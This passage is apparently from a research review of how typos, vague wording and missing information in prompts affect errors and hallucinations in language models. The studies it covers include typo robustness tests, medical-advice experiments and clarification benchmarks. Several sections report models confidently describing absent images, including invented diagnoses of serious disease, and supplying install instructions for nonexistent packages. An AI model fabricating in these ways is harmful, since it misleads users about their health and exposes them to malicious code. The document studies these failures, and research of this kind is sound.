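Answerability has no adjusted estimate because answerable and unanswerable questions were too different to match. Its odds ratio of 0.33 also partly reflects the scoring. Watson and colleagues instructed the judge to mark a reply incorrect if the question had no applicable reference answer, so even a model that sensibly declined to answer would be marked wrong. The same problem could affect unspecific questions, because the scoring has no category for abstentions and a reply of "Which Tesla do you mean?" would not match the answer key. The study therefore measures failure to give the expected answer, and an unknown share of the replies counted as hallucinations may be requests for clarification.

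With so many questions, statistical significance is little help in deciding which differences matter. The difference for rare words is easily significant, but after adjustment it is about one percentage point. Unusual vocabulary slows human readers down, but it apparently had little effect on GPT-4o.

None of the 17 features measures spelling, grammar, punctuation or slang. Even if one had, the paraphrasing would have made an effect hard to detect. GPT-4o would most likely reword "wich contry has the most lakes" as six correctly spelt questions, and the label would depend on its answers to those. A faithful paraphrase of "Tell me about Tesla", however, is just as vague as the original, so the method can detect harm from vagueness. Because it probably hides most of any harm from typos, the lack of a result on typos isn't evidence that they are harmless.

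### Length and reading difficulty

In *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 on 2,075 mental-health questions that people might ask when distressed. GPT-4o wrote each question in the first person from a combination of user background, topic, situation and emotional tone. Three people checked each reply for false clinical statements and invented resources, and experts settled disagreements. They found hallucinations in 134 replies (6.5%). The rate was 10.9% for questions about medication and zero for administrative and legal ones.

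Ni and colleagues then formed 76 pairs, each with one prompt that drew a hallucination and one that didn't. The prompts in each pair were matched on the estimated risk of failure given the user's background, the topic and the tone, but could describe the situation differently. The prompts that drew hallucinations averaged 21.9 words and a reading level of grade 12.7, compared with 17.1 words and grade 10.1 for the others. Both differences were statistically significant. Similar comparisons for tone and for the user's background found no significant difference.

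The reading level comes from a formula that Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975) published in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, a report for the US Navy:

grade level = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Here a higher score means harder text, the reverse of Flesch's scale. Because the formula includes sentence length, the differences in length and grade are not independent. If every prompt were a single sentence, the 4.8 extra words alone would add 1.9 grades, most of the 2.6-grade gap.

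A prompt can also be longer and harder to read without being sloppier. A careful sentence with a subordinate clause and the full name of a drug scores as harder to read than "cant sleep, meds not working??". GPT-4o wrote every prompt, and although 29% of the situations came from natural sources such as online support forums, its rewriting would have removed most of the original typos. If anything, these results link wrong answers to elaborate prose.

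Other failing prompts were short and vague. Ni and colleagues looked for near-identical prompts that had succeeded, found at least one for 61 of the 134 failures, and had GPT-4o score the differences from 0 to 3. Ambiguity averaged 2.77 and missing clinical details 2.65, while contradictions scored close to 0. One example was "How long does depression last?", where the suggested fix was to specify a depressive episode and the group of people concerned. These scores are rough. Two people who rated a sample of the pairs came within one point of each other 78% of the time, compared with the 62.5% expected from random scoring.

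Watson and colleagues got the opposite result for length when they pooled all their questions. Longer prompts had a lower risk of hallucination, with an odds ratio of 0.81 for each step on a rescaled measure of length. But their measure included any passage supplied with the question, and a passage makes a prompt longer and also easier, because it contains the answer. When they separated the formats, risk stayed low at every length for questions with a passage and rose with length for open-ended ones. That agrees with Ni and colleagues, whose prompts were all open-ended. The pooled figure is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups removes or reverses a trend found within them.

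The two measures of sentence structure seem to conflict in the same way. Complex clauses were associated with higher odds of a worse label, while a higher number of clauses was associated with lower odds (odds ratio 0.77). Longer prompts tended to have more clauses, so the clause count probably has the same problem.

### Comparing the directions

| Study | Longer prompts | Harder-to-read prompts | More formal prompts |
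|---|---|---|---|
| Rawte and colleagues, 2023 | No separate result | Mixed | Fewer hallucinations |
| Li and colleagues | Not measured | More hallucinations | Fewer hallucinations |
| Watson and colleagues | Fewer errors overall, more in open-ended questions | More errors with complex clauses | Not measured |
| Ni and colleagues | More hallucinations | More hallucinations | Not measured |

The columns are less comparable than they look. Rawte and colleagues measured formality by counting word classes, while Li and colleagues asked people whether a question sounded professional. Two of the studies calculated readability with a formula, and another relied on opinion. Advice to write more formally and more readably can also conflict, since stating the context usually takes more words. The version of the Nobel question without the name scored better on one scale and worse on the other.

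The most consistent finding is that underspecified prompts and wrong answers go together. Watson and colleagues found more errors on unspecific questions, and ambiguity stood out among the failures that Ni and colleagues examined. The formality results fit this pattern if formality partly measures how much context a prompt spells out. This is decent evidence of a correlation, at least for the models tested, the newest of which dates from 2024.

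Studies that correlate wording with wrong answers are better evidence that the two are associated than that one causes the other, because the subject of a question affects both its wording and its difficulty. Someone asking how two antidepressants interact has to use longer words than someone asking whether exercise improves mood, and the model is more likely to get the interaction wrong however the question is phrased. Matching questions by topic only partly solves this problem, since both of these could count as "treatment". Adding more questions doesn't solve it either. With 370,000 questions, Watson and colleagues could estimate the associations very precisely, but they describe their evidence as quasi-causal at best.

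If difficult subjects account for much of the correlation, improving a question's wording should help less than the correlation suggests. Li and colleagues also had ChatGPT refine the questions before answering them, and the share of replies containing a false statement rose in three of the five domains.

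## Experiments that add spelling, grammar and style errors

Since 2025, several teams have published experiments that ask models the same questions with and without typos, so the subject of a question can't explain a difference in the answers. When about one word in ten contained a typo, most of the models tested lost a few percentage points of accuracy, and heavier errors lowered accuracy further. But nearly all of these experiments counted wrong answers or changed advice, and only one, a test of programming requests, counted things that the models made up.

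### How researchers make the errors

The crudest method is to let a program edit letters at random. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) inserted or replaced letters at 3% of the positions in patients' messages. Even at this low rate, the program damaged 4 of 30 words in the paper's example, because one wrong letter spoils a whole word. It turned "should" into "gshould" and "past" into "pastV", a typo few people would make.

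*LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) introduced errors into 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in each question. The errors were mistyped, doubled or missing letters. One question begins "Which ov thr following fallacies happens" and has errors in 7 of its 23 words.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tried to imitate real typists in 12 languages. Their program replaces a letter with its neighbor on the keyboard, adds a letter, drops one, or swaps two that a touch typist would hit with different hands. Long words attract more typos, so the program chooses words with this probability:

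chance of choosing a word = √(letters in the word) ÷ sum of √(letters) over all words

A nine-letter word is therefore one and a half times as likely to get a typo as a four-letter word. The program doesn't alter numbers, whether written in digits or words, because changing them would change the problem. Readers of English judged on average 10 out of 15 resulting sentences natural, compared with about 5 out of 15 when a program ignored the keyboard layout.

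Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, collected real typos by searching Wikipedia's edit history for words that editors had changed by one letter. They found 9,370 in English alone. However, a program decided where to put the typos in the test sentences, and it misspelt 9% to 15% of the words.

None of these papers bases its error rates on real messages to chatbots, so it is hard to say which rates are realistic. One wrong word in ten seems plausible for a hurried message on a phone. Zhao and colleagues went up to seven in ten, and hardly anyone would send a message like that without noticing the errors. The results at low error rates are therefore the best guide to ordinary use, while those at high rates mainly show how many errors a model can tolerate.

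Typos can do more harm in Japanese. People usually type it by spelling words in Roman letters, which software converts into Japanese characters. Typing "sanka" produces the word for participation, but "sanak" produces two unrelated characters and a stray k. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) reproduced these errors by converting questions into Roman letters, changing the keystrokes and converting the result back into Japanese characters.

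### Where accuracy falls and where it barely moves

Kodavali and Singh tested 12 publicly downloadable models, ranging in size from 1 to 14 billion parameters. Their main test was MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions on many subjects. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, calculated from their published scores for each model.

| Error | In 10% of words | In 30% of words | In 50% of words |
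|---|---|---|---|
| Mistyped letter | 1.6 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| Missing letter | 1.3 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| Doubled letter | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

All 12 models lost accuracy with every type of error, at every level tested, so the effect is real, but at the lowest level it amounts to one or two extra wrong answers per hundred questions. Doubled letters did the least harm, perhaps because they leave all the original letters in place.

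On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, typos made no consistent difference. Kodavali and Singh suggest the typos mattered little because the questions were so hard. A simpler explanation is that most of the models were already close to guessing. Nine of the 12 scored below 33% on the clean questions, where guessing would get 25%, so typos could do little to lower their scores.

Kodavali and Singh also report two gains from typos that probably reflect a faulty baseline. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam with up to ten options per question, one small Gemma model scored 7% on clean questions and 22% when a tenth of the words contained typos. Another rose from 9% to 29%. They count this as robustness, but typos are unlikely to triple a score, and 7% is worse than guessing. The other ten models all did worse with typos in half the words, by 3.7 points on average.

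Zhao and colleagues tested 18 models with up to 13 billion parameters on a wider range of tasks, putting typos only in the test material and not in the instructions. The effect of the typos depended heavily on the task. With one typo for every ten words, the Qwen models scored almost the same as before when judging whether one sentence follows from another, but their reading comprehension scores fell from just over 50% to about 45%. Arithmetic word problems suffered most at higher typo rates. The Gemma models trained to follow instructions fell from about 48% to 33% on these problems at four typos per ten words. A chain of calculations gives a misread word more chances to spoil the answer. Putting more worked examples in the prompt raised scores but didn't reduce the loss from typos.

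The effect of errors also depended on the language. At the lowest level of added errors, averaged over all tasks, scores in English fell from 62.3 to 58.8 for Qwen and from 57.5 to 55.8 for OLMo, a third family of models, but rose slightly for Gemma, from 56.4 to 57.5. Qwen's score fell almost twice as much in Bengali, from 38.3 to 31.6, and Gemma's fell from 57.3 to 50.5 in Russian. Occasional errors in English therefore do less harm than the averages over all languages suggest.

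The kind of typo can matter as much as the number. Zhao and colleagues gave one Gemma model the same arithmetic problems with three kinds of typo. With one typo per ten words, the model solved 54% of the problems with their keyboard typos, 53% with typos from Wikipedia and 47% with random edits. With seven per ten words, it solved 39%, 16% and 12%. Some edits in the Wikipedia list replace a word with one that has a different meaning, which changes what the question asks and so isn't a surface error. These edits may explain part of the gap at the higher typo rate.

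Studies disagree about which tasks are fragile. Judging whether one sentence follows from another was among the most robust tasks for Zhao and colleagues, but Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues found it the most sensitive of their three, with losses of 4 to 6 points. Losses on sorting requests by their purpose, such as playing music, were less than one point. The number of errors may help explain the disagreement, since Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues point out that their sentence pairs were longer than the requests and so contained about three times as many. They also used older models, trained separately for each task, so their results are weak evidence of how a chat model behaves.

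Mibayashi and Ohshima tested 11 models on 384 multiple-choice questions in Japanese, adding each kind of error to about a tenth of the characters or words it could affect.

| Error | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.9% |
| Two keystrokes swapped | 56.2% |
| One keystroke replaced | 54.2% |
| Wrong word with the same sound | 60.5% |
| English word half-converted into Japanese characters | 60.9% |
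| Letters and digits in their wide form | 61.0% |

Swapped and replaced keystrokes lowered the score of every model. The other three errors made almost no difference on average, even though some look bad to a human reader. In one question, the word for "currently" became "original sin", which sounds the same, and the model still identified the Nintendo console in question from the context. However, these three errors could only affect questions that contained a listed sound-alike word, an English word, or ordinary Latin letters or digits. Many questions may have changed very little or not at all, in which case the flat scores are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem.

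Swapped keystrokes lowered scores much more on everyday common-sense questions (from 84.7% to 73.8%) than on exam questions (from 56.3% to 53.8%). Common-sense questions tend to be short, so one ruined word can remove much of the meaning. If that explains the difference, a typo should do more harm in a short prompt than in a long one.

### Whether larger models resist better

Zhao and colleagues say that larger models are more robust, while Kodavali and Singh find no consistent advantage. This apparent disagreement may arise because Zhao and colleagues measured the loss as a share of each model's clean score. The table shows their losses at one typo per ten words, both as a share of the clean score and in points calculated from their scores and percentages.

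| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (1, 4 and 12 billion parameters) | 2.4 points (9.9%) | 2.9 points (5.7%) | 2.3 points (3.7%) |
| OLMo (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 1.7 points (9.5%) | 2.5 points (7.9%) | 1.7 points (4.3%) |
| Qwen (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 1.7 points (5.7%) | 4.0 points (8.2%) | 2.9 points (5.7%) |

In the Gemma and OLMo families, larger models lose a smaller share of their score to typos, but only because their scores are higher to begin with. They lose about as many points as small models do. The results in LANTERN are similar. With typos in half the words, the smallest Llama model lost 5.5 points on MMLU, a Llama model with eight times as many parameters lost 7.1, and phi-4, the largest model in the test, lost 6.8. Phi-3.5-mini, a smaller model related to phi-4, lost the most, at 10.6 points. Kodavali and Singh suspect that typos hurt the Phi models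 because those models were trained on cleaner, partly machine-written text, but they didn't test this.

Small models can also look robust because their scores are already close to chance. In the Japanese study, replaced keystrokes lowered the score of the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, by only 2.1 points, compared with 9.3 points for a model with 20 billion. But the smallest model scored 35.2% on clean questions, about 10 points above the 25% expected from guessing. Both models lost about a fifth of the part of their score above 25%.

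For a user, percentage points are probably the better measure, because they give the number of extra wrong answers per hundred questions. Choosing a bigger model doesn't reduce the number of points lost to typos, but its higher accuracy more than offsets the loss. On MMLU, phi-4 scored 70.1% with half the words mistyped, higher than any of the other 11 models scored on clean text.

None of these experiments tested the best models of late 2026, so it is unknown how far the results extend to them. The only leading commercial model in any of the typo tests is GPT-4, from 2023. Newer models start from much higher scores, so they may lose fewer points on tests that are easy for them, but evidence from models with 1 to 20 billion parameters can't show whether they do.

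### Bad grammar on its own

None of these studies changed grammar alone. Their programs edit letters, spaces and capitals, but don't drop articles, misuse tenses or scramble word order. The Wikipedia typos include a few grammar mistakes, such as "je veut" for "je veux" ("I want") in French, but Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues didn't score them separately.

This leaves out errors that many users worry about. Gourabathina and colleagues meant their typos and extra spaces to represent patients with limited English, among others. But someone still learning English is more likely to write "since two days I have pain" than "feWw days". The first is ungrammatical but has no spelling mistakes, and the typo experiments don't show how a model handles it.

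### Medical advice and the patient's way of writing

Gourabathina and colleagues tested whether a patient's writing style affects the advice a model gives. They made nine altered versions of each of 61 questions written for fictional cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit. Two versions changed or removed signs of the patient's gender. The rest added typos, extra spaces, exclamation marks, hesitant wording ("I think", "maybe") or colorful wording ("Oh god"), or put everything in capitals or lower case. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med then answered the questions.

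The researchers also used the smaller of the two Llama models to extract three decisions from every reply: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed a test or another medical resource. They ran each message three times. They also measured how often the advice changed when they repeated the original message, and subtracted that rate from the rate for each altered version, so chance variation alone shouldn't produce a difference.

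MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* misreported the paper's main result as a "7 to 9 percent increase in self-management suggestions". The 7% to 9% includes all changes in the advice about home care, both toward and away from it. The table shows the two directions separately, in percentage points above the rate for repeated runs of the original.

| Change to the message | Advice on home care changed either way | Changed towards home care | Changed wrongly towards home care |
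|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Hesitant wording | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colorful wording | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Average for all nine changes | 7.3 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

The shift towards home care averaged about 5 points, but for typos it was about 1 point, which isn't statistically significant. If the first two columns are shares of the same set of cases, as the paper's definitions suggest, most of the extra changes after typos went towards more care. The last column uses clinicians' own answers, which were available for only some of the messages. By that standard, typos led to slightly more bad advice to stay at home, but the 1.8-point estimate has a margin of error of 1.6.

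Style had a bigger effect than spelling. Colorful wording changed the models' advice most often, and writing in lower case, which many people do in every message, pushed the models towards home care more than typos did. But a language model wrote the colorful and hesitant versions, and it sometimes changed the meaning as well as the tone. In the published example, a patient with a rash asks "Is this a side effect of my treatment?" In the colorful version, the patient asks whether it is "really" a side effect, which a doctor might also take as doubt.

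Gourabathina and colleagues then measured the models' general accuracy by asking them to diagnose 1,333 written medical cases. Typos lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points, depending on whether the case came as a description, a conversation or a summary. But swapping the patient's gender, in cases where gender shouldn't matter, lowered it by 7.4 to 7.7 points, and turning full stops into exclamation marks lowered it by 5.2 to 7.6. Since such different changes had similar effects, bad spelling may not be the cause. The models might, for example, have memorized some of the published cases and done worse on any altered copy. The experiment didn't include a clean paraphrase, which would have tested this. When Yang and colleagues added that control to similar medical tests, few effects remained significant.

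A follow-up compared the models with people. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, prepared 800 clinical texts with changes to gender cues, style or format, but no typos. The same three general models and a larger version of Palmyra-Med answered the three questions about care, and so did 36 medical students, none of whom saw two versions of the same case. To measure how stable the decisions were, the researchers used mutual information:

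mutual information = sum of P(a, b) × log [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

Here *a* is the decision on the original text, *b* is the decision on the altered text, and the sum runs over the four combinations of yes and no. The result is zero when the first decision doesn't help predict the second, and it rises as the two are more closely linked. The students scored higher than the models on almost every comparison of gender and style, which suggests that wording affected their decisions less.

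But the measure gives a low score to anyone who nearly always gives the same answer, even if they never change their mind. With base-2 logarithms, someone who says yes half the time can score up to 1, while someone who says yes 2% of the time can't score above 0.14. The models in MedPerturb almost never recommended home care and almost always recommended tests, so part of their low score comes from the formula. The students changed their advice far more than the models did when the researchers replaced the original text with a conversation or summary written by a model.

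In both studies, the researchers compared decisions and diagnoses but didn't check the replies for made-up drugs, symptoms or sources. A reply that tells a patient to rest at home when they should see a doctor may be dangerous without containing a false statement about medicine. The changes in advice are a good reason to be careful with medical chatbots, but they don't show that careless writing makes a model invent facts.

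### Misspelt names

A typo in a name can do more harm than one in an ordinary word, because the name may be the only part of the prompt that identifies what the user wants. Programming allows a clean test of this because programmers often download packages, which are collections of ready-made code, by name from a public registry, and anyone can check whether a name is in the registry.

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests that each contained a trap, most of which nobody could fulfill as written. Some named a package that doesn't exist, some asked for something mathematically impossible, and some misspelt the name of a real package. They gave these and 91 similar requests that could be fulfilled to 17 downloadable models, the largest with 671 billion parameters. A judge model marked each reply, and its marks matched human labels on 94% of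 a sample of 138 replies. If a model corrected a misspelt name and used the real package, its answer counted as correct.

| What the request named | Replies that treated it as real |
|---|---|
| A real package, misspelt | 14% |
| A nonexistent Python package | 63% |
| A nonexistent Rust package | 87% |
| A nonexistent JavaScript package from the npm registry | 94% |

The models handled most of the typos well. A misspelt name looks odd and closely resembles a real one, so a model can often work out what the user meant, but a well-spelt invented name gives no such clue. When someone asked for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", a JavaScript package that doesn't exist, the largest model replied with installation instructions, a list of options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models accepted the invented name. Attackers can register names that models tend to accept or invent, so that anyone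 who follows such instructions installs harmful code.

To estimate the effect of a typo, it is better to compare the 14% with the rate for correctly spelt real packages than with the 94%, which is for packages that don't exist. The models hallucinated on 5% of the 91 requests that they could fulfill, which suggests that a typo in a name adds about nine points. This is only a rough guide, because those requests cover many topics besides packages. Some of the 14% may also be replies that copied the user's misspelling into an installation command, which counts as fabrication because no such package exists, even though the user supplied the name.

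Larger size reduced hallucination more for typos than for invented names, at least among the smaller models. The benchmark groups misspelt names with three other kinds of request, such as asking for a JavaScript package in Python. On these requests, models with up to 7 billion parameters hallucinated 34% of the time, compared with 10% for those with 14 to 32 billion and 13% for those with 80 billion or more. On invented JavaScript and Rust package names, even the largest models hallucinated 85% of the time. Two-thirds of the hallucinated replies expressed no doubt.

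Dasu and colleagues also varied the tone by putting each request into one of ten templates. The table shows how often the models hallucinated on the 270 requests with each template.

| Template | Hallucinated |
|---|---|
| "For our internal docs, write a short … example" | 64% |
| "We're modernizing a service and need to …" | 63% |
| "Here's a task: … Write the implementation." | 61% |
| A bare command | 58% |
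| "My tech lead asked me to …" | 56% |
| "I'm on a deadline and need to …" | 52% |
| "Let's pair on this: … You drive." | 50% |
| "How can I …? Minimal working example." | 49% |
| "Quick question, how do I …? A short snippet is fine." | 44% |
| "I'm learning … and want to …" | 43% |

The chatty "Quick question" template did better than almost all the others, and the businesslike request for internal documentation did worst, which is the opposite of what we would expect if informality caused hallucination. Dasu and colleagues think the models are more likely to go along with a task that sounds like approved, routine work than with an open question. However, each request appeared in only one template, and each template had between 21 and 32 requests, so some templates may have drawn harder ones. The gap between the documentation template and the two templates with the lowest hallucination rates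 was about 21 points, but could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 34. The order of the templates stayed the same after the researchers adjusted for the type of request, so differences in request type probably don't explain it.

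## Experiments that remove information from the question

A question can be complete despite misspellings, or grammatical but missing a detail needed to answer it, like the Nobel question without Curie's name. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gives another example, "Who played Annie?", where the answer depends on whether the user means the 1982, 1999 or 2014 version. A model has to guess which one, even if it can recall every cast list.

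An experiment that removes information from a question and asks it again can separate the effect of vague wording from the effect of the question's subject, which a correlation between vague wording and errors cannot do.

### The same questions with and without a name

Sadi and colleagues did this with 142 factual questions, 78 on general topics and 64 on specialist ones, including the one that replaced "Geronimo" with "this chief". Both versions of each question are grammatical and share an answer key. Five downloadable models answered each version once, giving 710 replies per version. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any replies, so they couldn't choose a hypothesis to fit the results.

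| | Complete question | Name or other referent removed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered (coverage) | 98.3% | 66.3% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of answers given (selective risk) | 39.1% | 52.0% |
| Wrong answers per prompt | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Right answers per prompt | 59.9% | 31.8% |

When the name was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of prompts. About half of the answers they did give were wrong, a higher share than when the name was included. But because they answered only two-thirds of the incomplete questions, they gave wrong answers to about a third of them, slightly fewer than when the name was included.

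In 469 cases, a model answered both versions of a question. Removing the name turned 97 right answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into right ones, a net increase of 77 wrong answers. But the models also stopped answering about 229 questions that they had answered when the name was included. The published figures imply that about 106 of those answers had been wrong, so the total number of wrong answers fell.

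The missing name made the answers worse. On questions the models answered both times, the error rate rose from about 36% to 52%. The split of 97 to 20 is also too lopsided to be the ordinary effect of rewording, which tends to change answers in both directions. Declining easy questions doesn't explain the rise in selective risk, because the models' original error rate was higher on the questions they later declined, at about 46%.

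| Model | Asked or declined when the name was missing | Selective risk, complete | Selective risk, name missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.1% | 41.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.4% | 38.6% | 50.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.7% | 40.0% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 35.9% | 34.5% | 50.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 35.2% | 40.7% | 43.5% |

The models asked at similar rates, but the effect on their answers ranged from 18 points for Gemma 3 to less than 3 for Nemotron. Missing names raised the odds of an error by about the same factor in specialist and general questions. The registered main comparison was between complete general questions (28.9% wrong) and incomplete specialist questions (67.2% wrong). That 38-point gap is a poor measure of the effect of missing information because specialist questions are harder even when complete.

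Some of the wrong answers may come from misreading the request, since "Lakota" would be correct for a chief such as Sitting Bull. The raters didn't check whether the models had invented anything, so the experiment measures accuracy and abstention but not fabrication. A reply of "Apache" matches the answer key but may still be a guess that the prompt doesn't support.

### Whether a guess sounds like a guess

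A guess does less harm if the model admits that it is guessing. Sadi and colleagues counted an answer as hedged if it contained phrases such as "I think" or "might". Of the wrong answers to incomplete questions, 27.3% were hedged, compared with 22.3% of the wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions (5.7%) stated an assumption about who or what the user meant, or noted that something was missing. A text search found these 27 answers and may have missed others with unusual phrasing.

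Across both versions, 64% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40% of unhedged ones. But three-quarters of all wrong answers had no hedge, so the absence of a hedge is only weak evidence that an answer is correct.

One weakness of the experiment is that the raters could tell from the wording which version they were scoring. Another is that the fall in wrong answers per prompt depends on 247 replies that were later relabeled as abstentions. Under the original labels, roughly two-thirds of the incomplete questions would have counted as answered wrongly. The researchers published every original label so that others can check the change.

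Fourteen questions referred to answer options that the prompt didn't include, so even their "complete" versions were unanswerable. Excluding these questions, selective risk still rose from 34.1% to 48.8%. The models also ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting and were told to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged clarifying questions. More reasoning might have improved the guesses, but it wouldn't necessarily have led to more clarifying questions. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), a test of ambiguous programming requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer questions with its thinking mode on than off.

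### How often models ask what the user means

The models in that experiment asked clarifying questions far more often than models do on broader requests. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) started with 250 detailed requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant and removed information in two stages. In the paper's example, a user wants an article summarized in five bullet points about its economic implications. The first stage hides the goal by replacing "summarize" with "work on". The second also removes the details, which leaves "Help me work on this article". A language model then smoothed the wording of each version, so the vague requests read as fluently as the complete ones.

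None of the seven tested models asked a question on more than 11% of the vague requests. GPT-5.4 asked on 1.6% of requests with a hidden goal and 10.8% of those that also lacked details. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked on 8.8% and 8.4%, respectively, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 2.4% and 3.6%. gpt-oss-120b asked on 2.0% and 3.6%, although it had asked or declined on 31.7% of the questions with a missing name. The most likely reason is that "this chief" obviously refers to someone the user hasn't named, while a model can give a general reply to a vague request for help.

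In some of these cases, not asking for clarification was reasonable. Most people who received "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications" would write a summary. But models also seldom ask when a question clearly has several answers. On AmbigQA, a set of such questions, GPT-5.4 asked 5.1% of the time. Su and Cardie tested ten older models on questions from the same set, and the best also asked about 5% of the time.

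When Su and Cardie instead asked the models whether a question was ambiguous, most identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. They conclude that models often detect ambiguity without showing it. This may overstate the models' ability, because most of them also labeled many clear questions as ambiguous, and a model that labeled every question ambiguous would identify all the ambiguous ones. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask for clarification even less often, although a passage about one *Annie* film is no evidence that the user meant that film.

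Telling a model to ask questions helps, but it also makes the model ask when nothing is missing. Zhang and colleagues tried this instruction with Qwen3.5-27B and also trained a version of the model with rewards for useful questions.

| Qwen3.5-27B | Asked on complete requests | Asked when the goal was hidden | Asked when details were missing too |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 1.6% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
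| Told to ask | 42.8% | 38.4% | 47.2% |
| Trained to ask | 5.2% | 88.4% | 91.2% |

The instruction barely helped the model distinguish complete requests from vague ones, but training did help. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports the same problem with instructions. The models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. The trained model's results are probably a best case, because a program played the user and always cooperated when asked a relevant question.

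To be useful, a clarifying question also has to be about something the user cares about. In *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), a test with simulated users and 518 search requests, asking a single clarifying question recovered nothing usable about two-thirds of the time. Models often asked which region the user had in mind, but the user usually had none.

Guessing can do more harm when a model acts on the guess. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) gave 48 computer tasks to agents built from five recent models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4. With complete instructions, the agents finished the task and obeyed all the rules in 76.5% of runs. This fell to 12.5% when the instructions left out the goal and 19.4% when they left out details such as the data source. When the instructions left out the restrictions, the agents finished the task in 77.5% of runs but broke at least one restriction in every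 finished run. Those violations are weak evidence about the agents, since nobody can be expected to follow an unstated rule.

The software that connects the model to its tools also affected how often the agents asked questions. Agents using the program NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs with unclear or missing information, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for the other three programs. The same model may therefore ask more or less often in another app.

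### Missing pictures and attachments

The clearest evidence that missing information can lead to fabrication comes from prompts that refer to something the user never supplied. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models about pictures without including any. The models, among them GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described details of the nonexistent pictures more than 60% of the time on average. Adding the kind of instructions researchers commonly use in tests raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

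Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images that didn't exist, repeating each request 200 times. It often reported serious conditions, including heart attacks and melanoma. This could be dangerous, since someone whose photo failed to upload might be told they have skin cancer. The researchers prefer the term "mirage" to "hallucination" because the model invents the whole input, but describing a nonexistent picture in detail is still fabrication by any ordinary standard.

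Other tests with missing images are harder to interpret. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) removed the images from 1,116 science questions and found that 28 models pointed out the missing evidence and withheld an answer in only 9.2% of cases. It cautions that the other replies aren't all hallucinations, because the text still contained clues and the prompt asked for an answer.

Newer models may be much better at noticing a missing input. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's published test results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes 500 prompts with absent attachments or unfilled placeholders. Mythos Preview avoided inventing the missing content 93.8% of the time, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier Claude model. These prompts differ from those in *Mirage*, so the figures don't measure progress since then, but they show that a model can lack an input without frequently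 fabricating it.

### Requests spread over several messages

People often start with a vague request and add the details later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this works as well as giving all the details at once. In one arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. Eight melt each hour, leaving 12, so he needs five hours. In the split version, the user begins with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and then adds one fact per message.

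The researchers split 600 instructions in this way, covering six kinds of task from programming to writing summaries. Fifteen models scored on average 39% lower than when they received the whole instruction at once. As a control, the researchers also put all the pieces into a single message as a bulleted list. The models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. GPT-4.1 solved 91.7% of the arithmetic problems in their original form, 89.7% as a list and 70.7% when the facts arrived one at a time.

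By the last message, the models had received every fact. They could also try again after each new fact, since the conversation continued until they got the answer right or the facts ran out, but they still did worse. Laban and colleagues found that the models tended to offer full solutions too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on their own earlier mistakes. The gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction also more than doubled, to about 50 points.

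Repeating the facts helped only a little. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0% with complete instructions and 59.1% with instructions split across messages. When every message restated all the earlier facts, the score rose to 65.3%. The earlier wrong attempts were still in the conversation, which may be why the repetition didn't help more.

Later models have the same weakness to a slightly smaller degree. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on newer models and found a 33% drop in accuracy. On Python programming tasks, some lost only 10% to 20%. The training method in *Found in Conversation* (2026) recovered 75% to 100% of the loss. Until models improve, Laban's team advises users to have the model summarize all the requests so far, then paste that summary into a new chat.

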